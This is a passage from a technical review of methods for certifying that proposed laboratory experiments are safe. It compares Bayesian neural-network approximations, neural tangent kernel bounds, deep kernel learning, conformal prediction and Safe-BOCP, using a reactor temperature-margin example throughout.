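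For the reactor, suppose σ is 1 degree at both groups and the predicted margin in the gap is 8 degrees. Mean-field inference can raise σ in the gap to at most 1.4 degrees, and dropout to at most 1. At β = 2, the lower bounds on the margin are therefore at least 5.2 and 6 degrees, so both certifiers pass the run. If the right σ were 10 degrees, the lower bound would be −12. Better training or a different prior wouldn't raise these limits on σ, because they follow from the independence of the weights. The limits also apply to a Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal.

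This would matter less if the exact variance had no humps either, as in simple linear regression. Foong and colleagues therefore compared the methods on two clusters of points in a plane. HMC and an exact calculation for an infinitely wide network agreed almost perfectly, and both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout gave as little uncertainty in the gap as at the data, and their σ in the gap was often about ten times too small. With an error that large, a run in the gap that barely passes at β = 2 would be only 0.2 true standard deviations from the limit and have a 42% chance of being unsafe. Setting β to 20 would correct this in the gap but would rule out many runs close to the data, where σ was already somewhat too large.

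The theorem does not apply to deeper networks, but they can still be overconfident in the gap. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, both approximations can match any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired if the network is large enough. In their experiments, however, training did not find these solutions, and overconfidence in the gap persisted as they added layers. Even when they started from weights that already gave a suitably large σ in the gap, training removed it, so the problem lies partly in the objective that training maximises.

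Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, is more favourable to the mean-field approach. In a deep network, several layers of independent weights can together act like correlated weights, and methods that model the correlations explicitly do little better on standard image benchmarks. In Farquhar's example, a mean-field network with three hidden layers showed considerable uncertainty between clusters, though less than HMC did. That much uncertainty may be enough for classifying images, but a certifier needs σ to be large enough in every gap the search might enter.

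Underestimating σ in a gap also keeps the search from collecting the data that would reveal the error, because SafeOpt and similar methods run the experiments with the widest intervals. Foong and colleagues saw this effect in ship-propulsion data with 14 inputs. Each method started from 5 random points and added 50 more, always choosing the one with the highest variance. The table gives the prediction error afterwards, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1.

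| Method | One hidden layer, chosen points | One hidden layer, random points | Four hidden layers, chosen points | Four hidden layers, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, infinitely wide | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing points by their approximate variance was much worse than choosing at random. The mean-field network kept sampling the outer clusters and took no points from the clusters nearest the centre.

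### Far from the data

Outside the range of past experiments, being Bayesian does help. In a plain ReLU network that classifies experiments as safe or unsafe, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction, as Hein and colleagues showed. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a normal distribution over the last layer's weights keeps the limit below 100%. If w is the mean of those weights and λ_min the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance Σ, the confidence far away is at most

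1 / (1 + e^(−r)), with r = ‖w‖ / √(π λ_min / 8).

The network's score still grows in proportion to distance, but so does its standard deviation, and confidence depends on their ratio. A similar bound holds when the weights in all layers have a distribution.

How much protection this gives depends on λ_min, the variance of the combination of weights that the data determine best. With ‖w‖ = 2, the maximum confidence is 83% if λ_min is 4, 96% if it is 1, and indistinguishable from 100% if it is 0.01. Σ shrinks as the campaign collects more data, so the bound weakens. A larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the data, but also close to it.

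When the last layer predicts the margin itself, μ and σ likewise both grow in proportion to distance. The lower bound therefore settles on one sign, as it did for ensembles. There is one improvement. In an ensemble, the slopes can agree by chance, whereas here

σ(x) ≥ √λ_min · ‖φ(x)‖ and μ(x) ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖φ(x)‖,

so any β above ‖w‖/√λ_min makes the certifier refuse every distant experiment. Unfortunately, the same two inequalities hold for the experiments that the laboratory has already run, so this β makes it refuse those as well. A smaller β may separate near from far in a particular direction, but the theorem doesn't supply one.

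The difficulty arises because the variance grows only with the square of the distance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, attribute this to the network's finite number of ReLUs, none of which switches on or off beyond some distance. They add a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many ReLUs spaced evenly out to any distance. For a one-dimensional input, its variance at distance t from the origin is s²t³/3, where s² is a constant that the user chooses. The process has a mean of 0 and almost no variance near the origin, where the data lie after centring and scaling, so the user can add it to a trained network without changing the predictions.

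The standard deviation now grows like t^1.5, so it eventually exceeds any prediction that grows like t. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for classifiers, all classes become equally probable as t goes to infinity. The table shows the effect on a certifier in the five-network example from the previous section, which had a predicted margin of 2 + t and a variance of 0.02t². It adds a variance of 0.01t³ and uses β = 3.

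| Distance t | Lower bound without the extension | Lower bound with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 59.6 | −201 |

With the extension, the certifier refuses everything beyond a distance of about 13. But this distance depends on s². With a tenth of the added variance, refusals begin only at about 96, which may be beyond the range of the pumps and heaters. The theorem guarantees that the certifier refuses everything beyond some distance, but the laboratory has to choose s² to make that distance short enough. The extension also doesn't help in a gap between two clusters on either side of the origin, because it adds hardly any variance there.

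### Which surrogates find the best experiments

Li and colleagues compared seven surrogates for optimisation: a Gaussian process with a standard kernel, HMC, a version of HMC that reduces computation by using small batches of data, deep ensembles, a Laplace approximation, infinitely wide networks and deep kernel learning. The problems included standard test functions, six realistic tasks such as mobile-phone coverage, pest control and materials for cleaning up oil spills, and several problems with many input variables. For each surrogate, they recorded the best value found, averaged over ten trials on the test functions and realistic tasks.

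No surrogate performed best on every problem. HMC was the best approximation for networks of ordinary size and roughly matched the Gaussian process on the test functions. The networks clearly outperformed the Gaussian process on pest control but did worse on phone coverage. Deep ensembles did surprisingly badly and often stopped improving at noticeably lower values. They did much better with larger budgets, and Li and colleagues attribute their weakness to a lack of data, which is normal at the start of a laboratory campaign.

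Infinitely wide networks beat every other surrogate on the problems with many settings, where the Gaussian process did poorly. Those problems were a high-dimensional polynomial, the training of a small network to imitate a larger one, and a function drawn from a neural network, which naturally favours a neural-network surrogate.

None of these scores measures how many trials were unsafe. The closest thing to evidence about σ is a side experiment in which Li and colleagues combined μ from one surrogate with σ from another. HMC and infinitely wide networks often had the better μ, but Gaussian processes had the better σ. A better μ can improve a search even if σ is poor, but the lower-bound test needs both to be good.

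Later work has weakened the case for infinitely wide networks as optimisers. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont and colleagues found that the Gaussian process of Hvarfner and colleagues, which has a longer length-scale, did at least as well as these networks on all six problems and sometimes considerably better. Li and colleagues had not tested that Gaussian process.

By contrast, *High-Dimensional Surrogate Modeling for Closed-Loop Learning of Neural-Network-Parameterized Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that in controller-tuning simulations, infinitely wide networks handled large numbers of settings better than Gaussian processes with a Matérn kernel, a common and less smooth alternative to the squared-exponential kernel. Bayesian networks of finite width also did well until they required too much computation. The paper leaves safety to future work.

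### Infinitely wide networks are Gaussian processes

The output of a network is a sum of contributions from its units. If the weights are random and independent, this sum approaches a normal distribution as the layers widen, by the central limit theorem. In the limit of infinite width, a Bayesian neural network is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture. We can then compute μ and σ from the exact formulas, without approximating the posterior or training any weights.

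SafeOpt's proof therefore applies too. The laboratory still needs a bound B on the norm of g, now measured with the network's kernel. This bound is no easier to obtain than one for the squared-exponential kernel, and is probably harder to picture.

The kernel also behaves differently far from the data. In a ReLU network without constant offsets, doubling all the inputs doubles the output. One noise-free run with a margin of 2 therefore fixes the margin of every run whose settings are in the same proportions. At 100 times those settings, the model predicts a margin of 200 with a σ of 0 and certifies the run. Offsets restore some uncertainty, but μ and σ still both grow in proportion to distance. The cubic growth in the extension by Kristiadi and colleagues comes from placing ReLUs at ever greater distances, and infinite width alone does not produce it.

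### Confidence bounds from the neural tangent kernel

Ordinary training also links networks to kernels. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the output is almost linear in the weight changes. Two experiments then count as similar if the weight changes that alter one prediction also alter the other. The neural tangent kernel is the infinite-width limit of this similarity, d(x)ᵀ d(x′), where d(x) is defined as in the Laplace approximation.

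Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, used this idea for NeuralUCB, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses one of several actions and learns from the rewards. It adds a multiple of σ to each predicted reward in order to try promising but uncertain actions. A certifier would subtract it instead and test whether

f(x) − γ √( d(x)ᵀ Z⁻¹ d(x) / m ) ≥ 0, with Z = λI + Σ d(xᵢ) d(xᵢ)ᵀ / m.

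Here f(x) is the network's prediction, m is the width of its layers, λ is a constant that keeps the weights near their starting values, and the sum runs over past experiments. The expression has the same form as μ − βσ, with γ in place of β. In the proof, the true function corresponds to a set of weights that, with probability 1 − δ, stays inside a region of known size in every round. This limits errors in both directions, so it could support a lower bound as well as an upper one.

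Zhou and colleagues assume only that rewards are bounded, but the formula for γ still contains a norm bound, which the user has to supply. The proof also requires a width of at least

m ≥ C · T⁷ L²¹ (log m)³ / λ⁷

for T rounds and L layers, where C is an unspecified constant. If λ, C and the logarithm are all set to 1, a campaign of 100 runs with a two-layer network needs about 2 × 10²⁰ units per layer. Further conditions grow with the number of candidates in each round, so choosing from a million molecules makes matters worse. Zhou and colleagues note that the requirement is probably stricter than necessary. In their own tests, which lasted 10,000 or 15,000 rounds, the networks had 20 or 100 hidden units, and they replaced the theoretical γ with a constant, picked as the best of several values.

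A tighter bound comes from Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, who also allow units smoother than ReLUs. For a network that is wide enough and has trained long enough, the extra error terms become negligible and the multiplier is

β = B + 2ν √( ln(1/δ) ),

where ν is the noise level. With B = 3, ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 3.35. However, the bound assumes that the choice of past experiments did not depend on the noise in their measurements. In a proposal loop it does, since a run that happens to look good leads the search to try similar ones. The theory also places every input on a sphere. A laboratory that scales each list of settings to length 1 makes a recipe indistinguishable from the same recipe with every setting doubled, unless it adds a coordinate to keep them apart.

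*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested whether practical networks behave as the kernel theory predicts. One condition, taken from a theory of fast training, limits how much d(x) may change as the weights move. A shallow network trained on just 16 data points violated it even at a width of 10 million. A standard image network missed it by many orders of magnitude, and more training data made the violation worse. Even wider networks might comply, and the condition concerns training speed, so these results are only indirect evidence about σ.

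Their test of NeuralUCB is more direct. When γ was set by the theory, it quickly grew so large that the algorithm explored almost all the time and often did no better than random choice. Increasing the network's width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A constant γ of 0.01 worked best, but nobody could have known that value in advance. A certifier using the theoretical γ would refuse nearly everything, and one using a constant γ would have no proof behind it. SafeOpt users face the same choice with β, but with an exact Gaussian process, many campaigns can at least start at the theoretical value.

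Wenger and colleagues got good results by choosing the scale of the uncertainty to make the observed data as probable as possible, a standard technique with the Laplace approximation. The technique suits an algorithm that can learn from poor choices, but it doesn't guarantee that an error bound holds for untested experiments.

Newer theory does not require enormous width. Oliveira (2026), in *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization*, builds a kernel by treating the network's output as a function of its weights. The analysis covers finite-width networks with smooth units and allows earlier results to influence which experiments come next. If some setting of the weights reproduces g exactly, a formula in those weights bounds g's norm, and with a Matérn kernel over the weights the bound is the same for every setting. To use this bound, the laboratory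 has to justify the claim that its network can represent g exactly.

The resulting kernel is hard to compute, so Oliveira bounds it by a standard kernel multiplied by a constant. The theory shows that a finite constant exists, but certifying safety would require its value. The main theorem shows that, in a search over a finite list of experiments with a single best one, the average shortfall from the best experiment shrinks towards zero. The search may still run bad experiments along the way, so the theorem does not yet prove safety.

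### Deep kernel learning

In deep kernel learning, where a neural network supplies the inputs to a Gaussian process, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = k₀( h(x), h(x′) ),

where h is the network and k₀ an ordinary kernel such as the squared-exponential one. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, h has two hidden layers of 32 units each. The formulas for μ and σ stay exact for a given h. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it matched the Gaussian process on some simple functions and did poorly on an irregular one.

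If h is fixed before the campaign, k is an ordinary kernel and the Gaussian-process theorem applies, provided the norm bound B is valid for k. Usually, though, the program trains h on the campaign's own results. The kernel then depends on the measured margins, but the theorem assumes a fixed kernel. In addition, σ does not include uncertainty about h.

Training can make h dangerously insensitive to differences between experiments. If all past runs were safe and had similar margins, a network that gives them nearly identical features fits the data well. If h shrinks all distances to a tenth, the certified region in the worked example (margin 2, B = 3) extends 6 from the tested run instead of 0.6. If the features stop changing beyond the tested run, the certifier assigns every experiment there a margin of 2 and a σ of 0, and passes them all. An ordinary Gaussian process is protected far from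 its data because it returns to the prior, but here that happens only if the features also move away from those of the tested run.

Stenger and colleagues cite work in which poorly chosen kernel settings led to safety violations in ordinary safe optimisation, where a kernel has only a handful of settings. A deep kernel has thousands, and the laboratory fits them to the same few results that the certificate depends on. The laboratory can avoid reusing the results this way by training h on older data and freezing it before the first new run, but it must then justify a norm bound for that h, and do so again whenever it retrains the network.

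## Conformal prediction: error rates calibrated on past experiments

The confidence bounds for neural networks all depend on assumptions a laboratory can rarely justify, such as a bounded norm, an enormous width or a prior over weights. Conformal prediction needs none of these. It measures a trained model's errors on past experiments left out of its training, and uses those errors to set the safety margin. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s, as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) recount in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over experiments, and it requires new experiments to resemble the old ones in a precise sense.

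### A lower bound from held-out errors

Split conformal prediction usually produces an interval around each prediction, but a certifier needs only the lower end. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) gives a one-sided version, which works as follows for the reactor.

1. The laboratory divides its past runs at random into a training set and a calibration set of n runs.
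2. It fits any model, such as a neural network, to the training set.
3. For each calibration run, it computes the score s = μ(x) − y, the number of degrees by which the model overestimated the measured margin y.
4. It sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. This score is q.
5. The lower bound for a new run is μ(x) − q, and the run passes if this is at least 0.

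With 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 6 degrees, a run with a predicted margin of 8 has a lower bound of 2 and passes, while a run with a predicted margin of 5 fails.

This version subtracts the same 6 degrees for every run, however unfamiliar. Dividing each score by the model's σ gives the bound μ(x) − qσ(x), which is the usual test with q in place of β. If a network's σ is half the true value for every run, the scaled scores double, q doubles, and the error cancels. Conformal prediction can therefore correct overconfidence that is the same everywhere, but not a σ that is right near the data and ten times too small in a gap, because the same q applies to both.

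*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the choice of score the most important decision in practice. A bad score makes the bounds uselessly wide, but the guarantee still holds.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

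The model is fixed before calibration starts, so the n calibration scores and the new run's unknown score are exchangeable too. Ignoring ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It exceeds q only if its rank is above k, which happens with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), at most α. A score above q means the measured margin lies below the lower bound, so the bound fails with probability at most α.

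A run that passes and turns out to be unsafe has a lower bound of at least 0 and a margin below 0, so its bound has failed. Therefore

P(certified and unsafe) ≤ α.

The proof uses no property of the network or of g. But the probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new runs. With 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, almost one laboratory in ten would, by chance, draw a calibration set that leaves the real failure rate above 8%.

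Exchangeability also requires calibration data from unsafe runs when some proposals are unsafe. If 10% of the proposed runs would overheat, about 10% of the calibration runs must actually have overheated. A laboratory with records of only safe runs therefore has a calibration set that is not exchangeable with such proposals.

### The smallest error rate that n experiments can support

When k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, set q to infinity in that case, and the certifier then refuses everything. Avoiding this requires (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or

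α ≥ 1/(n + 1).

| Tolerated rate α | Calibration runs needed | Time at one run an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 19 hours |
| 1% | 99 | 4 days |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 12 weeks |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 114 years |

With exactly this many runs, q is the largest overestimate in the calibration set, so a single outlier can make the certifier reject nearly every experiment.

The error rate in the 0.05% row keeps the total risk for 100 proposals to 5%. Every candidate the certifier checks counts as a proposal, even if the laboratory never runs it. Screening a million molecules with the same 5% limit would take almost 20 million calibration experiments. Unlike a Gaussian process, conformal prediction makes no assumption about how likely very large errors are, so it can't put a probability on errors rarer than those the laboratory has had a chance to observe.

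### When only a few proposals pass

The guarantee limits unsafe certified runs as a share of all proposals. A laboratory cares about their share among the runs it will actually do. If p is the share of proposals that pass, then

P(unsafe, given certified) = P(certified and unsafe) / p ≤ α/p.

With α = 1% and p = 2%, the limit is 50%. Out of 10,000 proposals, 200 pass and the guarantee permits 100 failures. All 100 may be among the 200 that pass, if the bounds for the other 9,800 are correct.

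Failures tend to collect there because a model that overestimates the margin can pass an unsafe run. Jin and Candès show this with 41,127 molecules, about 3% of which are active against HIV. An active molecule here corresponds to a safe experiment. They trained a small neural network, calibrated it on a fifth of the data and picked the test molecules for which the conformal method left "active" as the only plausible label. About 80% of the picks were inactive at 90% coverage, and more than 35% were inactive at 99% coverage. In both cases, coverage over all the test molecules was almost exactly as stated.

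The laboratory can lower α to compensate. If 2% of proposals pass, keeping the unsafe share of passing proposals below 1% requires α = 0.02% and at least 4,999 calibration runs. But fewer proposals pass at a lower α, so α must then be lowered again.

### Conformal selection

Jin and Candès break this circle with a method that chooses from a whole batch of m proposals at once. It first gives each proposal a p-value:

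p-value = (1 + number of calibration runs with s > μ(x)) / (n + 1).

The count is the number of calibration runs in which the model overestimated the margin by more than the margin it predicts for the new run. An error that large would mean the new run is unsafe.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses, then finds the largest k for which at least k proposals have a p-value of αk/m or less, and selects those proposals. If it selects 2% of the batch, each selected run has a p-value of at most 2% of α. Dividing this limit by the selected share, as in the calculation above, gives α again. With 999 calibration runs, 1,000 proposals and α = 10%, selecting 20 runs requires p-values of at most 0.002. For each selected run, at most one of the calibration errors may exceed the predicted margin.

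Jin and Candès prove that the expected share of wrong choices is at most α if the data are exchangeable. The table shows the results for about 8,200 HIV test molecules, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

| Permitted share of inactive molecules | Actual share | Molecules selected | Share of all active molecules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 26.5 | 7.9% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 64.2 | 17.4% |
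| 50% | 49.5% | 240 | 41.0% |

So the method fixes the certified-share problem, but at the strictest setting it missed 92% of the active molecules. It also stayed within its error limits on 30,060 drug-protein pairs, where the required binding strength differed from protein to protein.

The repair limits the average share of errors over many batches, and an empty batch counts as having no errors. A method that selected nothing in nine campaigns and only unsafe experiments in the tenth would meet a 10% limit. The limit also applies to the selected batch as a whole. If a laboratory runs only the two most potent of 26 selected molecules, both could be among the two or three bad ones that the limit permits. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) and *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develop intervals for selected items, which would at least give the laboratory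 an error bar for each shortlisted molecule.

Large searches still need large calibration sets. With n calibration experiments, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so selecting 50 molecules from a million at α = 1% requires n to be at least 1,999,999. Jin and Candès also warn that the molecules a company has already screened may differ from those it wants to screen next, which would break exchangeability.

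### Why no method can promise 95% for every experiment

A marginal guarantee permits a bound that always holds with cold coolant and always fails in a small group of runs with warm coolant. A bound that holds with probability 95% at each setting x would be better, but Barber and colleagues recall a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showing that any method that guarantees this for every possible distribution has intervals of infinite expected length at almost every x on a continuous scale.

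Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that also applies to a lower bound. Take a setting x that the laboratory has never tried, and imagine a second world that differs from ours in one way. Each experiment there has a one-in-a-billion chance of being run at exactly x and having a margin of −1,000 degrees. In that world, the lower bound at x has to be −1,000 or less at least 95% of the time. But the records of 1,000 past experiments would differ between the two worlds with a probability of at most one in a million, so a method that uses only the records must behave almost identically in both. The argument works for a margin as low as we like and a probability as small as we like. The lower bound at x must therefore be minus infinity at least 95% of the time, and the certifier can pass x at most 5% of the time, however strong the evidence that x is safe.

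A Gaussian process escapes the theorem because its norm bound B excludes a sudden spike at x.

Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of experiments. Ordinary conformal prediction with α = 0.5% achieves this, by the same arithmetic as for certified runs. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can achieve it with substantially shorter intervals. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists later compromises, including one by Zhang and Candès that assumes the scores follow a mixture distribution.

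It is easier to guarantee the error rate within each of a few groups fixed before calibration. The laboratory can compute a separate q for cold, medium and warm coolant, and the guarantee then holds within each group. With α = 1%, every group needs 99 calibration runs of its own. Grouping by many settings soon becomes impossible, since dividing each of 20 settings into "low" and "high" creates about a million groups and requires over 100 million runs.

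### Weighting past experiments

A search for higher yields will choose different runs from those in the records. Tibshirani and colleagues adjust for this on the assumption that only the choice of settings has changed, so that the same settings still give the same distribution of margins. Each calibration run gets the weight

w(xᵢ) = probability of choosing xᵢ now / probability of choosing xᵢ before.

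For continuous settings, these are probability densities. To find q, the program adds up the weights of the sorted scores in order until the sum reaches a share 1 − α of the total. The total includes the weight of the new run, whose unknown score counts as infinite.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of similar test cases, but only 82.2% after resampling that favoured certain conditions. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8%.

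The floor on α now depends on the new run. If its weight is more than a share α of the total, q is infinite and the certifier refuses the run. The weights of past runs average 1, so the laboratory needs roughly

n ≥ w(x)(1 − α)/α.

For α = 5%, this gives the usual 19 runs if the new search chooses x as often as the old one did. If it chooses x 50 times as often, the laboratory needs about 950 runs. A weighted certifier therefore tends to refuse experiments that the old selection rule would rarely have chosen, whereas a Gaussian process tends to refuse experiments far from its data.

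If the rule that chose the past experiments could never have chosen the new one, the weight is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. The condition that the old rule could have chosen the new experiment is called the overlap requirement. A laboratory that has always used exactly 1 gram of catalyst can't certify a run with 2 grams by reweighting its records.

The laboratory also has to know the weights. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that correct coverage depends on knowing this ratio exactly or estimating it very well, which is hard for experiments with many settings. If chemists picked past runs by judgement, nobody knows how likely each run was to be chosen. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and average coverage was 91.0%. But one type of classifier sometimes gave a 100% probability that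 a case was new, which implies an infinite weight, so they capped the probability at 99%. In a certifier, such a cap could let through experiments that have no overlap with past ones.

### When past results choose the next experiment

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the new selection rule doesn't depend on the calibration results, but in a proposal loop it usually does. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this situation feedback covariate shift. The past experiments are independent draws from one distribution, and their results determine a new distribution from which the next experiment is drawn. The relation between settings and outcomes stays the same.

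If the laboratory has plenty of data, it can set aside calibration runs that influence neither the model nor the design, and ordinary weighting is then valid. For smaller datasets, Fannjiang and colleagues use every run for both training and calibration.

1. The program supposes that the new experiment x will have some outcome y.
2. For each past run, it retrains the model with that run left out and the pair (x, y) added.
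3. It works out how likely the resulting design rule would have been to choose the run it left out. Dividing by the original probability gives the run's weight.
4. It keeps y in the interval if the new experiment's error would not be unusually large among the weighted errors.
5. It repeats this for a grid of possible outcomes.

This normally means training n + 1 models for each possible outcome. For Gaussian processes and ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large coefficients), n + 1 models are enough for all outcomes.

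The first test used two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Other researchers had measured the red and blue brightness of all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, so the true value of every design was known. Fannjiang and colleagues trained ridge regression on 96, 192 or 384 proteins, then sampled a new protein with probability proportional to exp(λμ(x)), where μ(x) is its predicted brightness. The choice is random at λ = 0, while at λ = 6 a predicted brightness 0.5 higher makes a protein 20 times as likely to be chosen.

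For blue fluorescence, coverage never exceeded 92.4%. The guaranteed minimum was 90%, so the intervals were hardly wider than necessary. They widened as λ grew and narrowed with more data. With 96 training proteins and λ = 4, many already spanned the dataset's whole brightness range.

Fannjiang and colleagues also recorded how often the lower end of the interval exceeded the true brightness of one parent protein, which is very close to a safety test. For blue fluorescence, this happened more often as λ increased and the search became more aggressive. For red fluorescence, it happened less often once λ exceeded 2, even though the predicted brightness kept rising.

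The second test used a neural network and about 8.5 million variants of a virus shell for gene therapy, with 10,000 held-out variants for calibration. Coverage stayed very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7. Almost no intervals were infinite for λ up to 4, but more than 17% were infinite at λ = 7. A certifier would refuse every design with an infinite interval, even with this much calibration data.

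### Many rounds of design

The theorem of Fannjiang and colleagues covers a single round, but in a campaign each result influences the next choice of experiment. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that valid conformal intervals exist even then. Their method weights each possible order of the observed experiments by its probability. In a design loop, the unknown probabilities of the outcomes cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the program's own choices, which it can compute.

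The difficulty is the number of possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 experiments. When the first n experiments are independent draws, round t needs only about (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t) terms, but that is still 52 million for n = 32 and t = 5. Prinster and colleagues therefore consider only the last few rounds. With two rounds, the same case needs 1,332 terms, but the proof no longer strictly applies. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster approximation that takes all rounds into account.

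On the fluorescent proteins, the two-round approximation with ridge regression kept coverage above the target in all five design rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and the single-round method fell below it. When neural networks started with 32 training proteins and 32 calibration proteins, looking back three or four rounds was enough to maintain coverage over ten rounds. Some intervals were infinite, which Prinster and colleagues take as a sign that the search was too aggressive.

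These intervals are valid for a search rule fixed in advance. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that the guarantee no longer holds if the laboratory compares several rules and adopts the boldest one whose intervals look safe. The 2024 experiments suggest a way to avoid infinite intervals. When the program limited how strongly the search could favour any one experiment, the intervals stayed finite and coverage did not fall.

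## Conformal control of a whole campaign of experiments

Two conformal methods control how experiments are chosen instead of putting intervals around their results. Safe-BOCP, by Zhang and colleagues, counts the unsafe runs so far and adjusts the safety margin to keep the fraction of unsafe runs within a limit α. Conformal Policy Control, by Prinster and colleagues, limits how far a new method of proposing experiments may depart from an old one with an acceptable record.

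### A safety margin that reacts to accidents

Safe-BOCP uses the same lower-bound test as SafeOpt, μ − βσ ≥ 0, and chooses among the passing experiments in the same way. But SafeOpt computes β from assumptions about g, while Safe-BOCP adjusts it after every run. The program keeps a score e and updates it by

e ← e + η(u − a),

where u is 1 if the last run was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η is a step size, and a is the share of unsafe runs at which e would stay level. The score then sets the margin,

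β = Φ⁻¹( (1 + e) / 2 ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Scores below 0 count as 0 and give β = 0. Scores above 1 count as 1 and make β infinite, so that only the initial safe set passes and the laboratory has to repeat experiments it already knows to be safe.

For a campaign of T runs with a starting score of e₁, Zhang and colleagues set

a = ( αT − 1 − (1 − e₁)/η ) / (T − 1).

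With T = 100, α = 0.1, η = 2 and e₁ = 0, a is about 0.086. An unsafe run then raises the score by 1.83 and a safe run lowers it by 0.17. The table shows what happens if the first run is unsafe and all later ones are safe.

| Safe runs since the accident | Score e | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.83 | Infinite |
| 4 | 1.14 | Infinite |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 11 | −0.06 | 0 |

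At β = 0, every experiment with a positive predicted margin passes, and an experiment that barely passes is as likely to be unsafe as safe.

The guarantee holds for any g. An unsafe run can happen only while e is below 1, because the laboratory runs only known safe experiments when e is 1 or more. Suppose the campaign has V unsafe runs. Just before the last of them, e is at least e₁ + η(V − 1 − a(T − 1)) and below 1. Substituting the formula for a gives V < αT.

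A limit of α = 0.1 therefore allows 10 unsafe runs in a campaign of 100, although the strict inequality limits the program to nine. The proof also requires a ≥ 0, which with these settings means α must be at least 1.5%. If αT is below 1, even one unsafe run exceeds the limit, and a method that assumes nothing about g can never leave the initial safe set.

Safe-BOCP becomes more cautious only after an unsafe run. Near misses don't have this effect, because a run that stays 0.1 degrees below the temperature limit lowers the score as much as one that stays 20 degrees below it. Safe runs also make the program less cautious. In the example, the score is −8.6 after 50 safe runs, and six unsafe runs in a row can then follow before β becomes infinite, with β at 0 for the first five.

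### Violations that are hard to see

Noisy measurements can make an unsafe run look safe. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a run as unsafe when its measured margin is below a positive threshold, which they set so that, with probability 1 − δ, they count every unsafe run in the campaign. With 100 runs, δ = 0.05 and normally distributed noise of 1 degree, the threshold is about 3.3 degrees. Safe runs close to the limit then also count as unsafe. If the known safe experiments are that close to the limit, false alarms can keep the program repeating those experiments for a long time.

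*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) addresses safety violations that nobody can observe. In its example of a blood-pressure trial, a new treatment is unsafe if the patient would have done noticeably better on the standard one. The program replaces the missing outcome with a conformal upper bound, calibrated on data from the standard treatment. The bound sometimes fails and the program misses a violation, so it lowers α to compensate. The example tolerates violations in 1% of cases. With η = 2 and a starting score of 0, the trial would need at least 150 patients for a to reach 0.

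### How Safe-BOCP compares with SafeOpt

Zhang and colleagues first compared the two methods on a simulated problem with one setting and noise-free measurements. When both surrogates used a length-scale three times too long, more than 30% of SafeOpt's runs were unsafe for much of the campaign. Safe-BOCP kept the share below its limit of 30% throughout. It reached 97.5% of the best possible value by round 20, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5%.

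With the right kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt had no unsafe runs and reached about 83% of the best value in 20 rounds. Safe-BOCP reached 84.5% with a 10% limit on unsafe runs, so tolerating some unsafe runs gained very little when SafeOpt's assumptions held.

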